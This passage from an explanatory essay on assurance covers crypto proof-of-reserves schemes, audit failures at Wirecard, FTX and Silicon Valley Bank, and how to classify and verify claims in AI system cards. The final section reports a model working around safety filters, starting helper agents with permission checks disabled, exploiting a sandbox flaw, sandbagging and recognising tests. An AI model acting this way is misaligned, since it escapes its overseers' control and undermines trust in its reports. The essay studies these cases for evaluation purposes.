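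Hashing the two balances separately fixes the flaw. Chloe's version of the node would then cover 10 and 0 while Dev's covered 8 and 2, so the two hashes would differ and could not both lead to the published root. Summa, an open-source solvency project, fixes the flaw differently. Its documentation page *Merkle Sum Tree* acknowledges that it uses the "broken" tree, but qpzm explains in *Security Analysis of Summa Proof of Solvency* that it adds a cryptographic proof that each neighbour's hash was computed from the balance shown. A reviewer therefore has to look at the whole scheme before rejecting it for using the old formula.

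Exchanges have also made plainer mistakes. Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022), in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, studied systems in use and found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented them incorrectly. The errors included:

- **Weak hashes.** Some systems used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, or cut hashes down to 8 bytes. Somebody looking for two inputs with the same 8-byte hash needs roughly four billion attempts, which is little work for a modern computer. The exchange could then swap one balance for another without changing the root.
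- **Wrong inputs to the tree.** A hash protects only the data that goes into it, so an exchange can alter whatever it left out.
- **Misused bulletin boards.** Customers need to know that they are all looking at the same root. Otherwise the exchange can build a separate tree for each of them.
- **Customer IDs that are not unique.** If two customers each have 3 bitcoin and share an ID, the exchange can show both of them the same leaf and count 3 bitcoin instead of 6.

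A customer who runs the exchange's own checking tool would probably miss all of these. An independent reviewer has to read the specification and the code, and a report on the proof should name the reviewer and the version they read.

### What zero-knowledge proofs fix

The original tree also leaks information. Chloe learns that somebody has 2 bitcoin and that two others have 8 between them, and the public learns the exchange's total. Some exchanges, including Kraken, gave privacy as a reason for using a trusted auditor instead. A zero-knowledge proof removes this objection because it lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it.

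In *Provisions*, Dagher and colleagues replaced the visible balances with Pedersen commitments. To commit to a balance *v*, the exchange picks a random number *r* and publishes *g^v h^r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable group. The result hides *v*, and the exchange can't later open it as a different balance. Multiplying two commitments gives *g*^(*v₁*+*v₂*) *h*^(*r₁*+*r₂*), a commitment to the sum of the two balances. Anyone can therefore multiply all the commitments together to get a commitment to the total debt, without seeing any individual balance.

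When balances are hidden, the exchange could cheat by inventing a customer with a balance of minus 1,000 bitcoin, which would reduce its apparent debts by that much. *Provisions* therefore requires a range proof for every commitment, which shows that the hidden number is not negative and not absurdly large. For the assets, the exchange mixes its own addresses into a large list of other people's and proves that it holds the keys to enough of the coins, without revealing which addresses are its own. It then proves that the hidden assets cover the hidden debts. In tests with two million customers, the computation took hours and the proof was less than 20 gigabytes, so the scheme was already practical in 2015.

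An optional extension can detect exchanges that lend each other coins for their proofs. Each exchange publishes a value derived from each of its private keys, so two exchanges that use the same key will publish the same value. All the exchanges must base their proofs on the same point in the blockchain, or they could move the coins to a new address between proofs.

Binance uses a newer method, which puts customers' balances in an ordinary Merkle tree and publishes a compact zero-knowledge proof (a zk-SNARK) that they add up to the stated total. Outsiders can check the addition quickly without seeing the balances. According to Mohamed and Karame, generating the proof reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute for every 700 customers, or roughly a day for a million.

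None of these methods can detect a customer whom the exchange left out before the computation began, so customers still have to check that they were included. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's digital signature for every change to a balance. Outsiders could then verify that the exchange had not changed any balance without permission, and a customer who secretly agreed to have their balance recorded as zero would have to sign for it. This would solve much of the problem, but customers would need to look after cryptographic keys, and people often use exchanges because they don't want to do that.

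### What remains outside the proof

Even if the cryptography is perfect and every customer checks, the exchange has shown only that, at one moment, someone could sign for enough coins to match its customers' balances. Whether customers will get their money back also depends on several other things that no version of the scheme covers.

| What could be wrong | How the exchange still passes | Where to look |
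|---|---|---|
| It borrowed the coins | A lender sends them before the snapshot and takes them back afterwards | Loan records and transfers on the surrounding days |
| It has other debts | The tree contains only customers' balances | Full accounts, including related companies |
| Someone else has first claim on the coins | It pledged them as security for a loan, but can still sign for them | Loan agreements and confirmations from lenders |
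| It does not own the coins | The real owner shares a key or signs on its behalf | Custody contracts and legal advice |
| It guards the coins badly | A signature is no evidence of who else can get at the key | Tests of its controls over a period |

Making the exchange gather all its coins at one address wouldn't stop it from borrowing coins for the proof either. Dagher and colleagues considered this as a way to make lenders risk losing their coins, but a lender and the exchange can set up the address so that neither can spend without the other.

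More frequent proofs make it more expensive to pass with borrowed money. Pell, the issuer that borrowed $30 million overnight, would pay about $100,000 a year in interest to pass monthly proofs. To pass daily proofs, it would have to keep the loan all year and pay $3 million in interest, but a company that could afford this would still pass.

After FTX collapsed, exchanges rushed out proofs of reserves. Thomas Perfumo, head of strategy at the competing exchange Kraken, said in Blockworks' *Are Exchanges Falling Short on Proof of Reserves Efforts?* that many of these proofs left out liabilities altogether. He also warned against letting negative balances reduce total liabilities. Kraken was advertising its own method, but both points are correct.

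Some exchanges let their proofs become outdated. Crypto.com published one in December 2022, and its chief executive called it a step towards restoring trust. Wise (2026) reports in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* that the company has published none since, although other exchanges publish them monthly. The company still claims on its website to be working with Mazars, which stopped such work for crypto clients in December 2022. A customer today learns almost nothing from a four-year-old snapshot, though the lack of a newer one is not evidence that coins are missing.

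The largest recent test came on October 29, 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion in crypto from Binance. The exchange froze withdrawals for more than two days, and customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after it reopened, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). Binance was not shown to be insolvent. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reported that Binance said it had replaced about 95 percent of the stolen crypto from corporate, emergency and insurance funds and would bear the loss itself.

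Even a flawless proof on October 28 would have given no warning. Customers then needed to know how much money Binance had of its own. On the day of the theft, White (2026) wrote in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* that the loss might exceed the insurance fund. Comparing customers' coins with customers' balances does not show whether Binance could cover such a loss, which depends on the rest of its balance sheet.

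### The PCAOB's warning and the case for doing without accountants

In January 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden complained to the PCAOB that crypto companies were passing off reserve reports as audits, according to DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff warns investors (and auditors) about proof of crypto reserve reports* (2023). The PCAOB's Office of the Investor Advocate responded in March with an advisory, *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023). The staff, who were not speaking for the Board, warned that the reports probably do not address a company's liabilities or reveal whether it borrowed the assets. They also said the reports provide no assurance about internal controls or what happens to the coins afterwards.

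The staff also concluded that because these engagements are not audits, they "do not provide any meaningful assurance". This goes too far, because an examination, like an audit, gives reasonable assurance. Their better argument is that no uniform standard governs the work, so the result depends on which standard the company and its accountant choose. Their remark about liabilities is also less true of a scheme with a sound tree, which covers what the exchange owes its customers but not what it owes anyone else.

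Supporters of cryptographic proofs have long argued that customers should not need to trust an accountant. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* describes manual solvency audits as costly and prone to misuse, and proposes proofs that anyone could verify continuously. Chalkias and colleagues (2020) point to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. They also quote Stefan Thomas, who checked the reserves of Bitfinex and OKCoin in 2014 and admitted that, without such proofs, "you have to trust the auditor, i.e. me".

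This argument is right about the arithmetic. With a sound proof, an accountant can't hide a wrong total, and a customer can confirm one balance without anybody's permission. But the remaining problems in the table all concern contracts, other debts or staff conduct, and examining those requires access inside the company.

Accountants could also strengthen the proof. Jump Crypto suggests that auditors pose as ordinary customers, because the exchange could not easily identify their accounts and people would take their complaints seriously. Twenty such accounts among a million customers would have an 88 percent chance of exposing an exchange that left out a tenth of its customers at random. If it left out only 200 customers, the chance would be 0.4 percent.

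## Relying on a full financial audit

A financial auditor routinely checks the loans, pledges and other debts that a proof of reserves leaves out, and also looks at the whole year. An audit is therefore much stronger than a reserve report, but auditors sometimes accept bad evidence, and even a good audit leaves out things that readers want to know.

### One bank balance through an audit

Pell, the stablecoin issuer that borrowed $30 million overnight, illustrates the benefit of the extra work in a full audit. Suppose its financial year ends on June 30, so its accounts include the $100 million in the bank that night.

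The auditor starts with a risk assessment. She learns how Pell makes money and considers where its accounts could be materially wrong. Customers will leave if the cash looks short, so Pell's managers have a reason to inflate the balance on the night of June 30, and a friendly company could help them. She therefore plans more work on transfers around that date than on the office rent.

Next she tests Pell's controls, which are its procedures for preventing and catching errors. For cash, the main control is a monthly reconciliation, in which an employee compares Pell's ledger with the bank statement and explains any differences. She redoes a few reconciliations and checks that the same employee can't also send payments. If the control works, she can cut back on detailed testing.

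Then she asks the bank to confirm the balance. She writes to an address she found herself, and the bank replies directly to her, because anyone at Pell who handled the letter could forge the reply. She also asks whether Pell owes the bank money or has pledged the account as security. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to get the information directly from an outside source's records.

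Pell's bank would truthfully confirm $100 million, so the auditor still knows no more than the accountant who wrote the reserve report. She finds the overnight loan through the July bank statement. The loan belongs on the June 30 balance sheet, beside the $100 million owed to token holders. The interest Pell earned is another clue. At 4 percent, $100 million would have earned about $4 million over the year, but Pell received only about $2.8 million, which fits an average balance of $70 million.

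An auditor can't read every payment, so she examines the largest ones individually and samples the rest. Sampling is more likely to catch widespread errors than rare ones. If 5 percent of the payments are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are faulty, the chance falls to about 45 percent.

Finally, she considers whether Pell is a going concern, meaning whether it can stay in business for roughly another year. Pell owes $130 million and has $100 million, so there is substantial doubt. Pell has to disclose this in its accounts, and she has to draw attention to it in her report.

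If Pell does all that, the auditor can give its accounts an unqualified opinion even though Pell is still insolvent. The opinion means that the accounts describe Pell's position fairly, and readers have to read the accounts themselves to learn how bad it is.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the DAX, the country's leading stock index. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review by the EU's securities regulator. Three days later it filed for insolvency. EY had audited Wirecard since 2009 and had issued clean opinions on its accounts for 2014 through 2018, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court.

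EY refused to give a clean opinion on the 2019 accounts, so it never gave one on the full €1.9 billion. Its mistake was to accept smaller versions of the same balance in earlier years. At the end of 2015, Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million held by Citadelle, a trustee in Singapore that supposedly kept the money at the bank OCBC.

EY nearly discovered the fraud in March 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). EY asked Citadelle to confirm the balance, and a director there replied that Citadelle held no money for Wirecard. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, Wirecard's head of accounting said the director had meant "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle then confirmed the €150 million, and EY accepted the confirmation. Singapore police later charged the director with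 falsifying documents.

EY had received two contradictory letters from the same source, and the second came only after its client, Wirecard, had intervened. EY therefore needed evidence from someone else. But according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, EY did not ask OCBC directly between 2016 and 2018 and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there.

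In its defence, EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said it was legally required to rely on the trustee. Those laws might explain why a bank would not answer an auditor's letter, but they don't make the trustee's letter better evidence. EY could also have told Wirecard, as the supposed owner of the money, to bring some of it back to Germany, much as Mazars told Binance to move bitcoin.

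The weak evidence for the cash also supported much of Wirecard's revenue. On paper, partner companies in Asia generated half of its revenue and all of its profit. Martin Wambach, an auditor who investigated for the German parliament, found that EY had apparently checked this revenue for 2018 only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports that Wambach also found EY did not consistently audit the payment systems of two supposed partners. Wirecard's administrator later concluded that the partner business probably never existed.

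On March 16, 2017, EY told Wirecard that the evidence for some revenue from 2015 and 2016 was inadequate, and that it might have to qualify its opinion. It repeated the warning on March 29, but issued a clean opinion on April 5. Parliament's inquiry committee could not understand how EY had been able to do so, as the Bundesgerichtshof noted, and concluded that EY's auditors had made serious errors.

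A narrower engagement eventually helped expose the fraud. Wirecard hired KPMG for a forensic investigation in October 2019, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify €1 billion in foreign bank accounts (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020, *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*). KPMG had to answer specific allegations and did not have to sign the company's accounts afterwards, which probably made it easier to report that evidence was missing.

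Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY's German arm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new "public interest" clients, such as listed companies, for two years, according to The Independent. EY says it was deceived and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith.

Investors are still trying to recover their losses. In October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that they could not pursue the auditor through the collective test case against Wirecard (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026). Their lawyers now want to resume individual lawsuits that courts had suspended (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). The criminal court in Munich plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's former managers on January 14, 2027 (*WDH/Wirecard*, 2026).

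### FTX and an auditor who did not understand the business

FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had two clean audit opinions from the American firm Prager Metis, one for its 2019 and 2020 accounts and one for 2021. The SEC (2024) alleged in its complaint that the partner in charge did not understand crypto trading platforms, and that colleagues had raised concerns before the firm took the job. Other firms had already been unwilling to audit FTX.

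FTX gave the auditors documents showing that customers who deposited dollars had to wire them to bank accounts belonging to Alameda, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. An auditor who read these would want to know whether Alameda kept customers' money apart from its own, but the audit plan did not cover this. The partner later explained that he had thought customers sent their cash "into the exchange" and "into the blockchain".

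By the end of 2021, FTX's accounts showed that Alameda owed it $1.2 billion, up from zero a year earlier. This was about 44 percent of FTX's total assets, and it included two round-number transfers of $400 million each. Prager Metis relied on two pieces of evidence. FTX's management told the auditor that the debt came from a "treasury management agreement", and Alameda confirmed the amount in writing, with Bankman-Fried's signature.

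A confirmation is useful when the person giving it has no reason to help the client lie. Bankman-Fried controlled the lender and owned the borrower, so his signature added almost nothing to what FTX had already said. Auditing standards single out dealings between related companies for this reason.

FTX also kept its customers' crypto and cash off its balance sheet. An audit covers assets and liabilities, but the company and its auditor first have to decide which ones belong on the balance sheet. According to the SEC, Prager Metis could not reasonably assess FTX's decision because the firm did not understand what Alameda was doing with the money.

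The SEC brought two cases against Prager Metis that people often confuse. It filed the complaint about the FTX audits in September 2024. The independence case, which the SEC (2023) had filed a year earlier, concerned clauses in more than 200 other engagements between about December 2017 and October 2020, before FTX was a client. In those clauses, clients agreed to indemnify the firm, meaning they would cover certain losses if someone made a claim against it.

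Prager Metis and its California affiliate settled both cases on September 17, 2024, for a total of $1.95 million. This included a $745,000 penalty for the FTX audits, for which Prager Metis neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. On April 8, 2026, the SEC found that the partner had been negligent and barred him from practising before it as an accountant (*In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA*, 2026). He neither admitted nor denied the findings, and he can apply for reinstatement after two years.

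### Silicon Valley Bank and the question an audit does not answer

KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 accounts on February 24, 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later, on March 10. The bank's assets existed and its accounts showed the problem, although this looks like the worst failure of the three.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank report bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends, and is able, to hold them until they are repaid. The bank reported about $91 billion of bonds this way and disclosed that their market value was about $76 billion. The gap of about $15 billion was nearly as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion, so anyone who read these figures could see that the bank would be close to insolvent if it had to sell the bonds.

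On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure, not of KPMG's audit. It called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement and also blamed its own supervisors.

There is a reasonable case against KPMG. An auditor has to test the judgment that a bank is "able to hold" its bonds, which depends on whether depositors will stay. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, and deposits had fallen during 2022. An auditor must also consider whether the bank can survive for about another year. KPMG's report singled out only the estimate of losses on loans as especially difficult, not the bonds.

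Even so, the clean opinion is weak evidence of a bad audit. KPMG reported on whether the accounts fairly presented the bank's position in December. Many readers took the opinion to mean that the bank was safe, but its safety depended on what thousands of depositors would do in March. A going-concern warning might have helped those readers, but it could also have started the run. For a bank, the notes on uninsured deposits and the market value of bonds are more useful than the opinion.

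### What inspectors find when they check auditors

The PCAOB inspects audits of companies listed in the United States. It visits the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The main result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor lacked enough suitable evidence when it signed its opinion on the accounts, the company's controls over financial reporting, or both.

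The latest PCAOB inspection results for the six largest audit firms came out on August 13, 2026 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
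| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The PCAOB put the rate at 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. It inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and it faulted 66 percent of those it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

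The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' industry body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor who never checks the cash may still be right about it. But a deficiency does mean that the auditor gave more assurance than the work could support. If EY had skipped the same bank confirmation at an honest company, the audit would have been just as deficient.

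Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these rates suggest. They also review only selected areas of each audit. At EY in 2025, for example, they reviewed revenue in 42 of the 64 audits. An audit without a finding may still have problems in the areas they didn't review.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests instead that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the SEC has replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. It actually fell from 20 to 8 percent, and the article puts the chance that luck explains this fall at 1 in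 14,000.

That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or inspectors chose a different mix of audits. The article describes its explanation as speculative. The 8 percent figure may not mean that audits became more than twice as good in a year.

### Whether audits improve reporting, and why

To find out whether audits work, researchers have to compare companies with and without them. A few famous failures can't settle the question, because the errors that auditors make companies correct usually go unreported. Michael Minnis made this comparison in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2011), using private American companies, which can often choose whether to be audited. Audited companies paid lower interest on their debt, and their accounts were better predictors of future cash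 flows.

Well-run companies may be more willing to buy audits. In *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (2011), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied British companies after a change in the law made their audits optional. Those that kept their audits received better credit ratings, although they were audited both before and after the change. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing to be audited, since lenders could infer something about the company from that choice. Minnis's finding about cash flows is better evidence that audits improve the figures themselves, though companies' choice to be audited could explain some of that finding too.

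Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients had shares listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results are fairly good evidence that auditors do better work when somebody might check it.

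Inspectors need standards to compare audit work with, but standards are not enough. Auditors already knew they should confirm bank balances and question related-party loans when EY and Prager Metis failed to do so properly.

The case for liability is based more on argument than on measurement. Langenbucher and colleagues argue, plausibly, that stronger accountability would give auditors more reason to look for fraud. But legal action is slow, and the damages can be small. When Wirecard collapsed, German law capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million, and more than six years later the company's investors are still arguing about where they can sue. The indemnity clauses in Prager Metis's contracts also weaken the incentive, since an auditor has less to fear from careless work if the client has agreed to cover the cost.

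Inspection therefore has the best evidence of the three supports, but it depends on a regulator with enough staff and independence to do it well. Enforcement is also weakening. *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* (Jarvis, 2026) reports sharp falls in SEC settlements and PCAOB fines over auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose staffing and independence would also need protection.

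Someone relying on an audit should also check whether it is subject to inspection. Prager Metis, which audited FTX, had been registered with the PCAOB since 2003, but the PCAOB's regular inspections cover audits of public companies and brokers, and FTX was a private company. An investor who saw a registered firm's name on FTX's accounts could easily have assumed that the PCAOB inspected audits like that one.

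## Sorting a claim about an AI system by what could show it true

An auditor checking a company's claim that it has $100 million in the bank knows what evidence to ask for. A system card is harder to check because a single sentence may report a test score, describe a filter and offer reassurance about the future. Each of these statements needs different evidence, and for some, nobody can yet get enough.

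### Seven classes of claim

| Class | Example | What could show it true |
|---|---|---|
| Record | This model scored 81 percent on this test | The test logs, or a rerun |
| Practice | The company tested the model before release, as its policy requires | Dated documents, system logs and interviews |
| Capability | The model can find unknown flaws in software | One genuine success |
| Inability | The model cannot design a new biological weapon | No number of failed attempts, though they add support |
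| Safeguard | Filters stop people from getting help with weapons | Failed attacks give partial support |
| Disposition | The model does not pursue hidden aims | Its behaviour in many settings and studies of its internal workings give partial support |
| Overall risk | Releasing the model is acceptably safe | An argument from the other claims, plus a judgment about how much risk is acceptable |

To sort a sentence:

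1. Split it into pieces that could be true or false separately. Words like "and", "but" and "because" mark many of the joins, but some are less obvious. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company describes Fable's safeguards as strong, "which allows us to make it available to all users". The first half is a safeguard claim, and the second half implies a claim about overall risk.
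2. Note which model, version and date each piece concerns. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, so a test of one may not describe the other.
3. Ask what a single observation could do. If a log or document could settle the piece, it is a record or a practice. If one success would prove it, it is a capability. If one incident could disprove it but no test could fully prove it, it is an inability, a safeguard or a disposition. If even an incident would not settle it, it is probably a claim about overall risk, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

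Claims about inabilities, safeguards and dispositions are easy to confuse, because each implies that something won't happen. "The model will not help anyone make a nerve agent" could mean that the model lacks the ability, that a filter would block the answer, or that the model would refuse. A tester needs a version with the filter and the refusals removed to find out whether the model has the ability.

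*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) sorts claims into nine types by their role in the document, such as setting a threshold or promising future monitoring. This works well for Samadi's purpose of judging how clearly a developer has written its case. But the capability type includes both claims that a system can do something and claims that it cannot, and these need very different evidence.

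### One success and many failures

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them. One case would prove that the model can do this at all. An outsider would check that the flaw was real and new, that nobody helped, and that the model had not found the answer somewhere. OpenAI also claims that the model can do this across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which takes more than one success to prove. Those successes would still count as evidence if the model failed on some other system.

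A capability claim means that at least one way of using the model gets the task done. An inability claim means that every way fails, whatever the prompt, tools, budget or helpers, but a failed attempt rules out only the way the tester tried.

Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. Even if their attempts are typical of an attacker's, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. If the rate is half a percent, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker may also write better prompts than the testers, connect the model to software the testers didn't have, or use a method that somebody publishes next year.

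A test's result therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. A developer that hopes to report that its model can't do something has a reason not to try very hard. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: its models might be better at covert action, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

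Some inability claims still have good support. A model without any network connection can't send an email, whatever the prompt, and an engineer can inspect the system to check that there is no connection. But the claim depends on the isolation working. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files outside it.

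Other inability claims rely on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Opus 5 did about as well on automated tests as the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is still the stronger model in this field. The comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but it makes the conclusion about Opus 5 depend on the ranking being right and on Mythos 5 also being below the threshold.

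A developer can also avoid making the inability claim. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does and applies the corresponding protections. Readers then have to believe that the protections work, but not that the model is incapable.

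### Splitting one sentence

While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. According to the card, these cases "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one response from the model) and were aimed at finishing the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal".

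A reader can get five claims out of this sentence:

1. Anthropic monitored a certain set of completions. This is a practice, and the reader needs to know how much of the model's use it covered.
2. The monitoring caught these behaviours in fewer than one in 10,000 of those completions. This is a record, which an outsider could check by counting. In a million completions, it would mean fewer than 100 cases.
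3. The monitoring missed very few cases. This is a safeguard claim implied by the word "occurred". If the monitoring catches only half of such cases, the true rate is twice the rate it finds. An outsider could test this by planting known cases.
4. In the cases it caught, the model was trying to finish the user's task. This is a disposition claim about a small set of events, and reviewers could read the transcripts and see whether they agree.
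5. The model has no independent goals. This is a much broader disposition claim. Anthropic does not make it here, but a hurried reader may infer it. The cases it caught are weak evidence, because a model that was good at hiding a goal would be less likely to appear among them.

The second claim is easy to check, and its precise figure can make the whole sentence seem equally well supported. But the same summary gives a reason to doubt the third claim. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

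The Opus 5 card from July contains nearly the same sentence, also with "fewer than 0.01%". Because both figures are upper limits, a reader can't tell whether the rate rose or fell between the two models. The two cards also list somewhat different behaviours.

### Would an accountant accept the engagement?

Under ISAE 3000, before accepting an assurance engagement, an accountant must check that she can identify the subject matter and measure it consistently, that the criteria are suitable and available to readers, and that she can expect to get the evidence she needs. If a precondition is missing and the client can't fix it, she must turn the engagement down unless the law requires her to accept it. A client also may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence proves too weak.

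The IAASB requires suitable criteria to have five characteristics:

- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps readers make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they don't leave out anything that could change those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners get reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** the results are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** readers can understand the results.

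Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and its criterion is a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice virology test. Most readers would understand this criterion, and it is reliable because two testers would get about the same score. But it may not be very relevant, since answering written questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. It is incomplete if it leaves out other ways to help, such as finding suppliers. It is not neutral if the developer chose 60 percent after seeing the model score 55.

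The CB-2 threshold has roughly the opposite problem. Replacing a rare expert is highly relevant to the danger, but practitioners could easily disagree about whether a model has done it. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use it on difficult biology tasks. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model does not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have.

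Mowshowitz disputes another finding on the same card, that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, perhaps by as much as three. Either he or Anthropic may be wrong about the threshold. A practitioner would need criteria precise enough to settle the question before accepting the engagement.

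Developers also change their criteria. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. OpenAI (2026) noted on September 22, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added results from the new versions to the model's card. Both companies disclosed the changes, and improving a test is a good reason to change it. But it is hard to check a claim that a model passed without knowing which version of the test or threshold was used.

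The table shows which classes of claim meet the preconditions today. It is a judgment about typical claims, and a carefully worded claim may meet preconditions that most claims in its class do not.

| Class | Can a practitioner get the evidence? | Are there suitable criteria? | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Yes, from the logs | Yes, the test protocol | Yes |
| Practice | Yes, if the company kept records | Yes, if its written procedure is specific | Often |
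| Capability | Yes | Yes, for a named task under stated conditions | Yes |
| Inability | Only about attempts that failed | Rarely | Only if reworded as a record of those attempts |
| Safeguard | Yes about whether it is running, partly about whether it works | For a stated set of attacks, but not for "misuse is blocked" | In part |
| Disposition | Partly, but the model may recognize tests | No agreed measure of hidden aims | No |
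| Overall risk | Mostly indirectly | No agreed level of acceptable risk | No |

Claims about records are worth checking even though they are the easiest class to verify. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures and the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. It also had to remove a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview because the quotation came from a different model. These errors are small, but an outsider with the logs could have found them before publication.

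A developer could make an inability claim checkable by writing that "five specialists with these tools spent 40 hours each and did not succeed". A practitioner can check that sentence, and readers can decide how much it implies about a more determined group.

Safeguard claims also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. In August it loosened the model's filters to stop blocking harmless questions, and the model then blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The change may have added little danger, given its aim and because the model still refused work in fields such as virology. But a practitioner's report on the June filters would not have covered the August ones.

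### What financial forecasts can teach

Accountants already have rules for reporting on claims about the future. ISAE 3400, the IAASB's standard on financial forecasts and projections, treats the assumptions, the calculation and the outcome separately.

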